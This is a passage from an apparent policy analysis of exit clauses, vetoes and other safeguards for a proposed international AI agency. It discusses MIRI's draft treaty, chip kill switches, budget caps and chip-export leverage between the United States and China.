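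To illustrate their model with numbers, suppose that membership is worth 6 to a minority of states under the founding rules. If they leave without a legal right to do so, they lose 4 but gain 1 by escaping rules that still bind the others. The majority could then impose policies that reduce the value of membership by up to 9 before the minority left, so the minority could end up with −3 and would refuse to join. If the minority had a free right to leave, the majority could reduce that value by only 5, and the minority would still gain 1.

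The result changes if escaping the rules is worth 5 instead of 1. Even without an exit clause, the majority then has to treat the minority well to keep it from leaving, and the minority gains at least 1 by joining. Under the model, founders would therefore offer neither a veto nor a right to leave when the temptation to break away is strong, as it would be with training limits.

If each state had one vote in an AI agency, the United States or China might be outvoted. Daßler and colleagues note that this can happen even to powerful states if their preferences differ from those of other members. Either state would probably insist on a veto or a right to leave. It could use a veto to obstruct the agency from inside, as the United States does at the WTO. If the agency had no exit clause, the state might leave anyway, just as the United States stopped participating in the WHO, which has no such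 clause.

### The withdrawal terms in MIRI's draft

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that, like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would let members leave if their supreme interests are threatened, but would require twelve months' notice instead of three. During that year, the departing state would have to give up its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, or permanently disable them under supervision. After it leaves, the remaining members could still act against it if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. They would normally start with measures such as sanctions, but could go as far as sabotage or military strikes.

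These terms are meant to stop a state from spending its notice period preparing to race. They go further than the earlier treaties that Scher and colleagues reviewed. But a government that left in order to race would have no reason to hand over its chips, and an attempt to destroy them in the United States or China could start a nuclear war. A threat to destroy chips would be more believable against a smaller state, whose exit would matter less. According to the draft's own commentary, sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

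The commentary suggests that American and Chinese officials could agree to install switches in each other's data centres that would let either side permanently shut down the other's chips. Using a switch would not require the departing state's cooperation when it left. But each government would have to trust its rival not to use the switch in an unrelated crisis, and hackers might find a way to use it too.

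Another weakness of the draft is that a state could stop cooperating without giving notice. An inspection of a suspected site requires consensus in the Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China. Either could block an inspection of its own data centres and remain a member.

Yet the draft shows that a central design can contain some redundancy. Both states would run their own verification programmes, and the technical body would have to share all its information with both. If the body failed, each government would still have trained staff and a record of where the other's chips had been.

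### Other safeguards

A long notice period does little good if the departing state stops cooperating on the first day. The United States stopped funding the WHO as soon as it gave notice. Members of an AI agency could reduce this problem by paying dues in advance and storing inspection records outside the inspected country. They would still have no way to compel a leading state to admit inspectors during its final year of membership.

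A cap on each state's share of the budget would make the financial loss easier to absorb. If a member that pays 22 per cent leaves, the others must pay 28 per cent more to replace its money (22 ÷ 78). With a cap of 15 per cent, they would pay about 18 per cent more. The cap should cover donations as well, because the WHO limited each member's share of dues and still came to depend on American donations.

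Drafters could also make the treaty's entry into force depend on who has joined. A requirement that members hold 80 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity would, on current estimates, make American membership essential but not Chinese membership. Naming both states would avoid that problem, but it would let either demand concessions before joining, as Russia did over the Kyoto Protocol. Neither condition would protect against withdrawal after the treaty takes effect.

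The founding treaty could include an automatic fallback in case a leading state left. The training limits would lapse after six months, while the remaining members continued testing, accident reports and other shared work. The rival state could then stay in the agency without being the only one of the two to restrain its companies. Knowing that its exit would free its rival from the limits might also persuade a leading state to stay. But a leading state that secretly wanted to escape the limits would have a reason to provoke its rival into leaving.

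Members could also make access to advanced chips depend on membership. The MIRI draft would restrict states outside the treaty from importing chips and chipmaking equipment. This could be a powerful incentive for countries that import their chips, but the United States can already restrict chip exports without an agency. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that US restrictions of 16 November 2026 require licences for advanced chips shipped to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States.

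Indonesia and Brazil are founders of China's new AI organisation, so membership of one AI body may give little protection to a state that depends on a supplier outside it. To offer its members secure access to chips, an agency would have to control export licences or get binding promises from the governments that issue them. If the United States then left, it could withdraw its promise and cut off the remaining members' access to chips.
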